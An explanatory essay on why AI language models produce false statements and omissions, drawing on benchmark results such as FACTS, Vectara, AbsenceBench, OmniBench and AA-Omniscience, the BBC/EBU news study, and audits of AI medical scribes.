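Longer reasoning doesn't solve this problem. A chain of thought comes from the prompt, the model's parameters and the random choices made in sampling. If none of these contains any information about the birthday, the chain can't contain any either. Reasoning can at most help the model detect that it has no basis for an answer.

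Many factual questions lie between these extremes. A model can use reasoning to calculate Thorvik's age from two dates, connect a song to its singer and the singer to his mother, or rule out Einstein because he won the Nobel Prize. In each case the model already has the necessary facts, from the prompt or from training, and the reasoning steps combine them. In a survey of research on sea-cliff lichens, the model could check that an author was alive when a paper came out, but it could not work out which papers exist by reasoning alone.

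## Does a source in front of the model prevent false statements?

A document can supply a fact that the model lacks, which reasoning can't do. If missing facts cause most false statements, few should remain once the right document is in the prompt, apart from errors of reasoning. But if a strong association can override information the model already has, as the unused-knowledge view holds, errors should also remain wherever the source conflicts with such an association.

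The TrapQA results support the missing-facts prediction, because most models made no errors when given both scientists' profiles. But those profiles presumably agreed with what the models had learned in training, so the test could not show what happens when a source contradicts what a model has learned.

### How a model copies from its prompt

A language model carries information from earlier tokens to the current one through a mechanism called attention. The model represents every token as a list of numbers. From these lists, a unit called an attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token in the text so far. The query represents what the current position needs, a key represents what a token offers, and a value is the information the head passes on. With q for the query, and kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of token i,

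score: sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

weight: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. d is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1. If one token scores much higher than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight, and the output is almost a copy of its value.

Some heads specialise in copying, and researchers at Anthropic, who described them in 2021, called them induction heads. Suppose the model receives "Thorvik" as the two tokens "Thor" and "vik", and its summary so far ends in "Thor". A head in an early layer has already marked each token with the token before it, so the "vik" in the notice is marked "preceded by Thor". In a later layer, the induction head's query matches that mark, and the head raises the probability that "vik" comes next. This works even for names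 that weren't in the training data, so the model can correctly spell an invented botanist's name. The researchers demonstrated the mechanism directly in small models, but their evidence for large ones was less direct.

The model can't complete "Thorvik joined the museum in" by exact repetition alone, because the notice is worded differently. It has to match the meaning, and the notice contains five years that could fill the gap. If the match is poor, the summary may give 1958, which appears in the notice as the year of her monograph. A typical error in a summary is therefore likely to be a real detail in the wrong place.

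### When the source contradicts what the model has learned

Copying is only one influence on the next token. The model adds up the contributions of its heads and layers to give each possible token a score, and the difference between two tokens' scores determines their odds. Suppose the source favours the right token by c and the model's training favours a wrong one by m. If no other token is likely,

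probability of the right token = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − m))

An example with invented figures shows how memory (m) can compete with copying from the source (c). If a source names Leo XIV as pope, twelve years of text about Pope Francis might still give m a value of 4. The model then writes "Leo" 88 per cent of the time if c is 6, but only 27 per cent if c is 3. For a fact about Edda Thorvik, m is about zero, so the model gives the source's answer 95 per cent of the time even if c is 3. A real network doesn't separate copying from memory so neatly.

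The formula still predicts that models will make most of their errors on obscure facts when they have no source. When they do have one, errors caused by conflict with the source should involve familiar things that have changed or that the source describes in an unusual way. One can test this by changing a fact in a passage and checking whether the model's answer changes with it.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) includes some likely examples of conflict. In this study, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants' answers about the news. In late May 2025 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, wrote that the current pope was Francis and also that he had died on 21 April. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Both answers look like old associations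 overriding newer text, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled test because a citation doesn't show how much of the page was in the model's prompt.

### Long documents and added inferences

A longer text can make copying harder, because the attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 8 and every other token scores 0. In a text of 80 tokens, about the length of the Thorvik notice, the relevant token gets 97 per cent of the weight. In a text of 32,000 tokens, it gets 9 per cent. Training can offset this by producing larger scores, and a model has many heads, so the example shows why length might cause errors but not how many to expect.

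A model can also connect facts that its source does not connect. Peter Sullivan is a British man who spent 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened the case after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during the appeal. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it unfair to the police.

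Arithmetic can go wrong in the same way. In the summer of 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that most gave correct figures, but one day Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result wrongly includes arrivals on 1 August. Both input figures were accurate, so better copying would not have prevented the error.

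### The same models with and without a source

To measure how much a source helps, a study should test the same models with and without one. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on one set of questions with a source, another set without one, and a third set for which the models could search the web.

In the grounded test, each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request for a long answer based only on it, such as a summary, a rewrite or a reply to a question. The researchers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. The closed-book test has 2,104 short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, so the facts were probably in the models' training data. The researchers kept only questions that five other models had all failed. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which require several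 facts, and every model uses the same search engine.

The table gives the percentage of answers that automatic judges marked as accurate for seven of the models.

| Model | Document supplied | Closed-book | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
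| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

The two columns measure different things, so Gemini 3 Pro's better result from memory doesn't show that it is more accurate without a document. A closed-book answer is a single fact, while a grounded answer fails if even one claim lacks support or if it is too vague to meet the request. Long answers can therefore fail often even when the error rate per claim is low.

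The judges may also have been too strict. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers, and the raters found 21 per cent ungrounded. The published precision and recall imply that the two judges together would have marked about 30 per cent as ungrounded.

Comparing models within a column is safer. The 15 models' ranking on grounded answers is only weakly related to their ranking on closed-book questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.28 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). GPT-5 mini answered few of the closed-book questions correctly but was more faithful to documents than o3, which answered over half of them correctly. Staying faithful to a source therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from recalling facts.

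Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a model abstained. GPT-5 mini declined about 68 per cent of the closed-book questions and answered only 16 per cent incorrectly. With a document in the prompt, about 42 per cent of its long answers failed. The document made the model far more useful, but a user could still encounter errors more often because the model answered more questions and wrote more.

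The results on the search questions are the best evidence here for the missing-facts view. Claude 4.5 Opus gave wrong answers to about 56 per cent of the closed-book questions but only 10 per cent of the search questions. The two sets contain different questions, but the search set excluded any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so memory alone would seldom have been enough.

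Google built FACTS, and its own Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google, led on grounded answers. The two judges for that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third on it. Models tend to give their own output higher scores. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies to reduce this bias, but that does not help models from other companies. However, some of the search questions had been failed by Gemini models, which should have put Google's models at a disadvantage. The results date from December 2025, and newer models have since appeared.

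### Why strong models did badly at short summaries

Vectara's test is closer to ordinary summarising. The leading models scored so similarly on its original 1,000 articles that the ranking hardly distinguished them. On the harder collection Vectara introduced in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro, had the lowest rate, at 3.3 per cent.

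About half the articles are complex. Vectara contrasts a simple article, a journalist's account of her panic attacks, with a complex one, a manual for an electronic chip. In the manual, "BTMODE" appears repeatedly with different groups of pin numbers, each controlling a different setting. An attention head that copies whatever followed "BTMODE" earlier has several candidates, and general knowledge doesn't help identify the right one. Hallucination rates were higher on complex articles, as one would expect.

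Rates also rose with the length of the article. Longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that models read long texts less accurately.

The reasoning models perhaps did poorly because they draw inferences and add background knowledge, both of which the prompt forbids. Readers may find many of these additions as acceptable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were in FaithBench, but a strict count includes them. Other possible reasons are that reasoning models write longer summaries, or that Vectara's automatic judge is less reliable on technical text.

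It isn't clear that reasoning itself causes the errors. On the grounded part of FACTS, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored lowest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, scored highest. Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite differ in much more than their use of reasoning. A fair test would have one model summarise the same articles with reasoning on and with reasoning off, and compare summaries of equal length.

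### Summaries that claim more than the study found

A summary can be wrong without adding a single name or number. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models of papers from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

- It drops the quantity or group, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general.
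- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "did not result in" becomes "does not increase".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

One study found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary leaves out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim of safety that is not in the study's conclusion.

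Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, first with a simple request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
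| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The instruction made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested that explanation. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, helped. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7.

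The researchers also compared the models with experts who had summarised 100 full medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a summary containing broad conclusions were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. The researchers describe this as nearly five times as likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries had contained broad conclusions, about 55 per cent of the models' would have, which is less than three times as many. The gap is still large, and the experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

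These counts measure how often summaries broadened a finding, not how often they misled anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and few readers would object to "is associated with" in place of "was associated with". A broad claim may also be factual because other research supports it, even if it is not faithful to the summarised paper. *Generics in science communication* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings of general scientific claims by citing established knowledge or consensus. Even so, a doctor who asks what one trial found needs to know that trial's limits.

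Missing facts can't explain this behaviour, because the qualifications were in the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers in post-training prefer confident, widely applicable statements to precise and complicated ones. They add that scientists often overgeneralise, so models could have learned the habit from their training text. Both explanations are plausible, but neither makes the problem unavoidable, because the three Claude models had also learned from human writing and gone through post-training, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts.

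### What the news study measured

In the BBC and EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them.

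That figure includes answers with poor sourcing or missing context as well as those with false statements. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31 per cent of answers, including some that cited no source or cited one that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies affected 20 per cent, and 14 per cent lacked necessary context. Gemini also raises the overall figure a good deal. It had a significant problem in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three averaged about 34 per cent.

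In some cases the assistant reproduced its source accurately, but the source was unsuitable. Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. Gemini used a satirical radio item to answer whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. More accurate copying would not have prevented these errors, because they came from the choice of source.

Quotations are a clearer test of copying, and 12 per cent of the answers that contained them had significant problems with wording or attribution. When Perplexity quoted a union leader on Birmingham's refuse collectors, it changed her "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and her "no mitigation" to "without any compensation", all inside quotation marks. It kept her meaning and the figure of £8,000, but replacing a speaker's words with blander ones is acceptable in a summary but not in a quotation.

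The study has limits as a measure of ordinary use. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led it to cite irrelevant pages. The journalists judged how assistants treated their own organisations' work, and they did not rate any human-written answers for comparison. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication, so the findings are probably not limited to these broadcasters.

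For the BBC alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent, although the methods differed slightly, according to the EBU report. Articles such as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, when it was more than a year out of date.

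### How far summaries are safe

Only Vectara's test and the study by Peters and Chin-Yee are limited to summarising a text the user supplies. In the grounded part of FACTS, the user also supplies the text, but the tasks include rewriting and answering questions. In the news study and the search part of FACTS, the system first has to find its sources and decide which to trust. The 45 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk of pasting in an article and asking for a summary.

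Invented facts are now fairly uncommon when a model is asked to find information in a supplied source, especially when the request is narrow. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on single papers about microbes and cancer, using tightly constrained prompts. Hallucinations were rare in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but more frequent in smaller models. However, GPT-5's hallucination rate exceeded 10 per cent on Vectara's test, so the risk doesn't depend on the model alone. In the 2026 study, the larger models were still weak at criticising a paper's methods and spotting contradictions, which require more than finding the relevant passage.

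Supplying the facts therefore prevents many false statements, as the missing-facts view predicts. It does much less to stop a model from broadening a claim or connecting two facts that the source doesn't connect. A summary of the Thorvik notice will probably get her name and dates right. A more likely error is the statement that she showed that salt spray limits the growth of lichens. According to the notice, she only argued this, and only about the lower limit on north-facing rock.

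## Why answers leave things out

If a summary drops "north-facing" from Edda Thorvik's thesis, it makes a claim that she never made, and a reader who compares it with the notice can catch the fault. Other omissions leave every remaining sentence true. They take four main forms:

- A missing item in a list. A user asks which countries border Germany, and the answer names eight of the nine but not Luxembourg.
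- A missing qualification. The answer says that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial, but not that the trial excluded people over 65.
- An unexamined case in an argument. The answer recommends repaying a mortgage early because the interest costs more than savings would earn. It doesn't consider that the lender may charge a fee.
- An undisclosed gap in a search. A survey of lichen research cites only papers in English and doesn't mention that the system never looked for any others.

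A reader can notice that Luxembourg is missing by checking a map, but noticing the missing fee takes some knowledge of mortgages. The gap in the search is the hardest for a reader to notice, because the survey doesn't show which searches the system ran.

### Four possible causes

One possible cause is that next-token prediction doesn't include a list of what the answer still needs. The token that ends the answer becomes likely when the text looks finished, and a list of eight countries can look finished even if others are missing. A model can work around this by writing a plan first, because the plan becomes part of the text it continues. Reasoning before answering should therefore make answers more complete.

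*OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It tested AI products that could search the web on 1,267 questions in Chinese, most of them from real users of websites and apps. Other models graded each answer for completeness against a checklist and, separately, for factuality, partly by looking up the answer's claims. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Four of the products were tested both without and with extended reasoning, and the arrows in the table show the change. The other three were tested only with it.

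| Product | Average length | Completeness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 774 → 1,405 | 81.9 → 93.2 | 74.0 → 69.5 |
| Yuanbao | 1,996 → 1,457 | 89.5 → 92.5 | 70.9 → 66.9 |
| DeepSeek | 1,401 → 1,654 | 86.2 → 90.1 | 69.3 → 68.9 |
| Kimi | 770 → 1,118 | 81.3 → 79.3 | 73.4 → 73.0 |
| Gemini | 1,515 | 85.3 | 71.9 |
| Perplexity | 965 | 80.1 | 74.5 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 752 | 76.4 | 69.6 |

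Reasoning made answers from three of the four products more complete. Doubao's answers nearly doubled in length, which might explain their gain, but Yuanbao's became more complete while getting about a quarter shorter. Yuanbao's result fits the idea that planning helps, although Kimi's answers got longer and slightly less complete.

A second possible cause is that common items are more probable than rare ones. Suppose that 95 per cent of the texts about sea-cliff lichens name one famous botanist and 10 per cent name Thorvik. A model that has learned these frequencies will leave Thorvik out of nine answers in ten, and software that always picks the most probable token may never mention her. This is an inference from how models generate text, not a measured effect. One could test it by asking the model about each missing item afterwards. If the model then describes Thorvik's work correctly,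 it had learned the information but left it out of its first answer.

Length limits also cause omissions. If a complete answer would contain 60 points but training or the prompt limits the model to about 20, at least two-thirds will be missing, even if the model could have produced them all. With reasoning on, the four OmniBench products with the longest answers scored between 85 and 93 for completeness, and the three with the shortest scored between 76 and 80. The products differ in many other ways, so length may not fully explain the gap.

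Finally, a model can leave out claims because it gives them a lower probability of being true. Suppose a draft contains 20 claims that are each 95 per cent likely to be true and ten that are each 60 per cent likely. On average, 25 of the 30 are true, a precision of 83 per cent. Deleting the ten less likely claims raises precision to 95 per cent but also removes six true ones, on average. This is probably why the models that Li and colleagues trained to maximise FActScore became more precise by covering less.

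The OmniBench scores suggest a similar trade-off. All four products scored lower on factuality when reasoning was on, and the three most complete products had the three lowest factuality scores. But short answers aren't necessarily accurate. The answers from o4-mini were the shortest and least complete, yet they scored only a tenth of a point higher on factuality than Doubao's.

One weakness of the completeness scores is that models wrote the checklists. Wang and colleagues had several models, including Doubao and DeepSeek-R1, answer each question. Claude 3.7 then merged the answers into a standard answer, the checklist was drawn from that, and people reviewed the result. If all the models missed a point, the checklist probably missed it too. Doubao and DeepSeek may also have scored higher because their own answers helped set the standard.

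### Checklists for research reports

Expert-written checklists avoid some of this circularity. They are common in tests of "deep research" systems, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes two such tests. ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts and 2,593 expert-written criteria, about 26 per prompt, some of which concern things the user would want but didn't ask for. DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 narrower criteria, which software extracted from investigative articles by experts. People revised these criteria, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them.

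A total score on a checklist can hide the difference between missing and false content. Suppose two reports each meet 20 of 26 criteria, but the first omits the remaining six points and the second gets them wrong. They score the same, but the second would mislead its reader more. DeepResearch Bench II scores "information recall" separately from analysis and presentation, which helps isolate missing facts. A report can still contain everything on the list along with false statements that the list doesn't cover. *DRBench Pro* (2026) therefore treats factuality and coverage as complementary questions. It scores coverage on a tree of connected facts, so a report can lose marks for breadth or for depth.

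Some of these tests also look for omissions other than missing facts. *DEER* (2025) checks whether a report includes the items the user requested and whether it states its scope and limitations. The second check should catch some undisclosed gaps in a search. *RubricAtlas* (2026) has rules on necessary steps of inference and on how a report treats conflicting evidence.

Grades for individual reports are much less reliable than the long checklists suggest. In *RubricAtlas*, one automatic judge found fault with how easily key calculations could be checked on 32.9 per cent of questions, and another did so on 13.0 per cent. For the rules with reported figures, the judges' agreement on individual questions was at most 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more on which research systems had more faults overall. Such scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems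 than for identifying what one report has left out.

Omissions are also hard to judge. The general checklist in *Dr. Bench* (2025) includes two questions worth two points each, "Does the report cover all key aspects of the research topic?" and "Does the report avoid missing important background or variables?" To answer them, a judge has to work out what the key aspects are and then notice that one is missing.

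### Finding what someone has removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can notice what is missing from a text when they also have the complete version. In one type of task, the prompt contains a poem and a student's recitation of it, and the model must list the lines the student missed. The other types use sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from each text. The 4,302 tasks average about 5,000 tokens each.

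The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, so a model can't do well by repeating the whole poem. The table gives results for five of the models. The first two and DeepSeek-R1 used reasoning.

| Model | Average | Code | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
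| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |

These are low scores for a task that a simple program could do by comparing the two texts line by line. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can recite a long missing stretch without interruption but has to stop and start when the gaps are scattered.

The same models are much better at finding text that doesn't belong. In a test that inserted passages from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, three models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. For missing lines, they had scored 30 to 74 on the poems and 29 to 36 on the code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a sentence from *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem or a computer program. Inserting lines by the same poet would be a fairer test.

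Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to attention. A removed line leaves no key in the recitation for a query to match. To notice the omission, the model has to search the recitation for each line of the original and detect when a search fails. Because attention weights always add up to 1, a head that finds no good match still returns a mixture of poor ones.

To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The attention explanation predicts these gains, but the marker also shows the model where each gap is, which would help a person too, so the test can't show that attention is the cause.

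Reasoning helped only a little. It raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the average prompt length. The project page for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists only the original 14 models, all now old. Better evidence about newer models comes from medicine, where the missing information is a fact rather than a line.

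### Asking a model to check its work

AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, are a useful test because the transcript contains everything the note could have included. Doctors who reviewed 356 drafts for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found accidental omissions in 18 per cent and hallucinations in 11.5 per cent.

Such counts depend heavily on what the reviewer considers worth including. In earlier audits of scribes, omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which covers three commercial products, they made up 23.1 per cent. When the researchers had one model re-review 1,295 possible errors of all kinds, it confirmed 9.3 per cent under a strict instruction and 79.0 per cent under a lenient one.

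To avoid this problem, the same researchers built a test with known omissions for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They removed one fact from each of 293 notes, added or altered something in 202 others, and kept an intact version of every note. A GPT model then read each note with its transcript, using eight prompt and scoring designs. The researchers measured how often it rated the faulty version below the intact one, counting ties as half, so chance was 50 per cent. Depending on the design, the figure was 79 to 94 per cent for additions and alterations, but only 50 to 63 per cent for omissions. A Gemini model had the same weakness, with 95 to 96 per cent for additions and alterations and 55 to 68 per cent for omissions.

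Telling the model to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. In the simplest design, this instruction raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 9.6 to 40.3 per cent, and the share of intact notes it flagged from 8.9 to 31.8 per cent. Something similar probably happens when a user asks a chatbot "Did you leave anything out?" The model may well name an omission, but that is weak evidence that the answer was incomplete.

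Breaking the task into smaller questions worked better. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether the note contains each one. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives it something specific to look for, which "Is anything missing?" does not. Fox and colleagues tried two versions:

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, flagging only missing facts graded critical | 24.6% | 2.7% |
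| One prompt with extended reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If 180 of 1,000 notes had omissions and these rates held, the single prompt would flag about 66 of them and miss the other 114. It would also flag 51 complete notes. On notes from real products, the prompt was usable only after the researchers reset its threshold.

The step-by-step method works only because it checks facts individually. On average, intact notes covered 95.3 per cent of the listed facts and incomplete notes covered 92.9 per cent. These averages are close because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes a note's coverage. A coverage score for a research report has the same limitation if the most important point counts no more than any other.

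The test may favour checkers that list facts from transcripts, because the researchers built it the same way. They answer that a separately written checker of this type also did well, and that a physician sided with their checker on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best single-question judge. The physician was a co-author but did not know which judge had given which verdict. When the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the single-question judge flagged only four of 57 notes and the fact-listing checker flagged none.

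A checklist with gaps can also make a checker perform worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested several models on 24 faults in documents, first with the texts alone and then with a damaged record that the prompt presented as authoritative. GPT-5.5 caught 23 faults without the record and nine with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 23 to one, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. In nearly all the misses with the record, the model reported no problem at all.

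When a model checks an answer it wrote from memory, it has no source text, such as a transcript, to compare the answer with. It must list what the answer should cover by relying on the same training that produced the answer. Listing the main schools of thought before checking a survey may recover one that the model learned about in training but left out. It can't recover one that the model never learned about, and a list that looks complete might make the user less likely to search for it. Gaps in a search are easier to disclose, because the software can record every query and show it to the user.

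### Why readers miss omissions

A reader can look up a false claim, which may also conflict with something they already know, but an omission gives them nothing to check. To find a missing item, they need another list, and to find an unexamined case, they have to think of it themselves. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason.

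Experts may find omissions no harder to spot than false statements. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the false statements. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts overall. Doctors know what a reply to a patient should contain, so the study can't show how much worse people would do when reading about an unfamiliar subject.

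Readers may also overlook a model's omission because they would have left out the same thing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the invention. When the same doctors wrote notes on the six incomplete cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes lacked the item the model had left out. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing details were unimportant. It could also mean that the doctors and the model tend to overlook the same details, in which case the doctors would be unlikely to notice when a draft omits them.

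## Do newer models, web search and abstention remove the problem?

Many of the errors described so far come from models that their developers have since replaced. A newer model can make fewer false statements because it has learned more of the answers, or because it declines more of the questions it can't answer. If it can search the web, it may also find facts it hasn't learned. These improvements are easy to confuse because each lowers the number of wrong answers.

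### One benchmark over a year

AA-Omniscience tests models without a search tool and counts abstentions separately from wrong answers, so it can separate knowledge from abstention. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on the index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The highest score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in mid-September.

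| Model and date | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

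Artificial Analysis gives each model's index and either its accuracy or its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The other figures are calculated from these using the definitions and may be off by about a point. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in the April results from Jackson and colleagues, but it seldom abstained when it didn't know the answer. Model A in the earlier example of 100 questions has GPT-5.5's figures.

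Comparing two Anthropic models gives a rough estimate of how much knowledge alone can raise the index. In the September results from Jackson and colleagues, Fable 5.1 got 31 more questions in every 100 right than Claude 4.1 Opus, but only about seven fewer wrong. If Fable 5.1 had matched the older model's hallucination rate of 48 per cent, it would have got about 16 wrong instead of 24, and its index would have been 51. Its extra knowledge therefore raised the index by about 46 points, and its greater tendency to guess lowered it by about eight. This split is rough because the questions that Fable 5.1 still fails are probably harder than those it has learned to answer.

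Google's models improved in the opposite way, mostly by giving fewer wrong answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an index of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro soon after the launch, with an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's 39 per cent, so it got about 53 per cent right and 40 per cent wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an index of 33 by April. No model except GPT-5.5 had an accuracy above 56 per cent at that point, so Gemini 3.1 Pro got at most about 23 per cent wrong.

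The test changed in October. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped the easy questions and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers instead of a Gemini model. The company warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

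On this version, Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first. It got about as many questions right as GPT-5.5 had on the old version, but only about 5 per cent wrong. The change of version is unlikely to explain such a large difference in wrong answers, because dropping easy questions should make a test harder, and Fable 5.1 had similar results on both versions. The result also can't come from a Gemini grader favouring Google's models, since an OpenAI model now does the grading.

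### What abstention costs

Developers can evidently change the hallucination rate. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91 per cent for an earlier Google model. The rate is 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, and 11 per cent for Carbon. These figures do not conflict with the proofs that some errors are inevitable, because those proofs either assume a calibrated model or count abstention as failure.

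A lower rate isn't always better for the user. Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, but it isn't among the top three on the index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score. The third-place score was 46, so Argon answered at most about 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Carbon gives at least nine more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, and at most about three more wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

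In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the old version, at 1 per cent. It probably knew little about law or medicine, so it presumably declined nearly every question. At the other extreme, Fable 5.1 now gets about 68 questions in 100 right and 22 wrong. For a user who checks every answer, it would be a better choice than Carbon, because it scores higher if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point.

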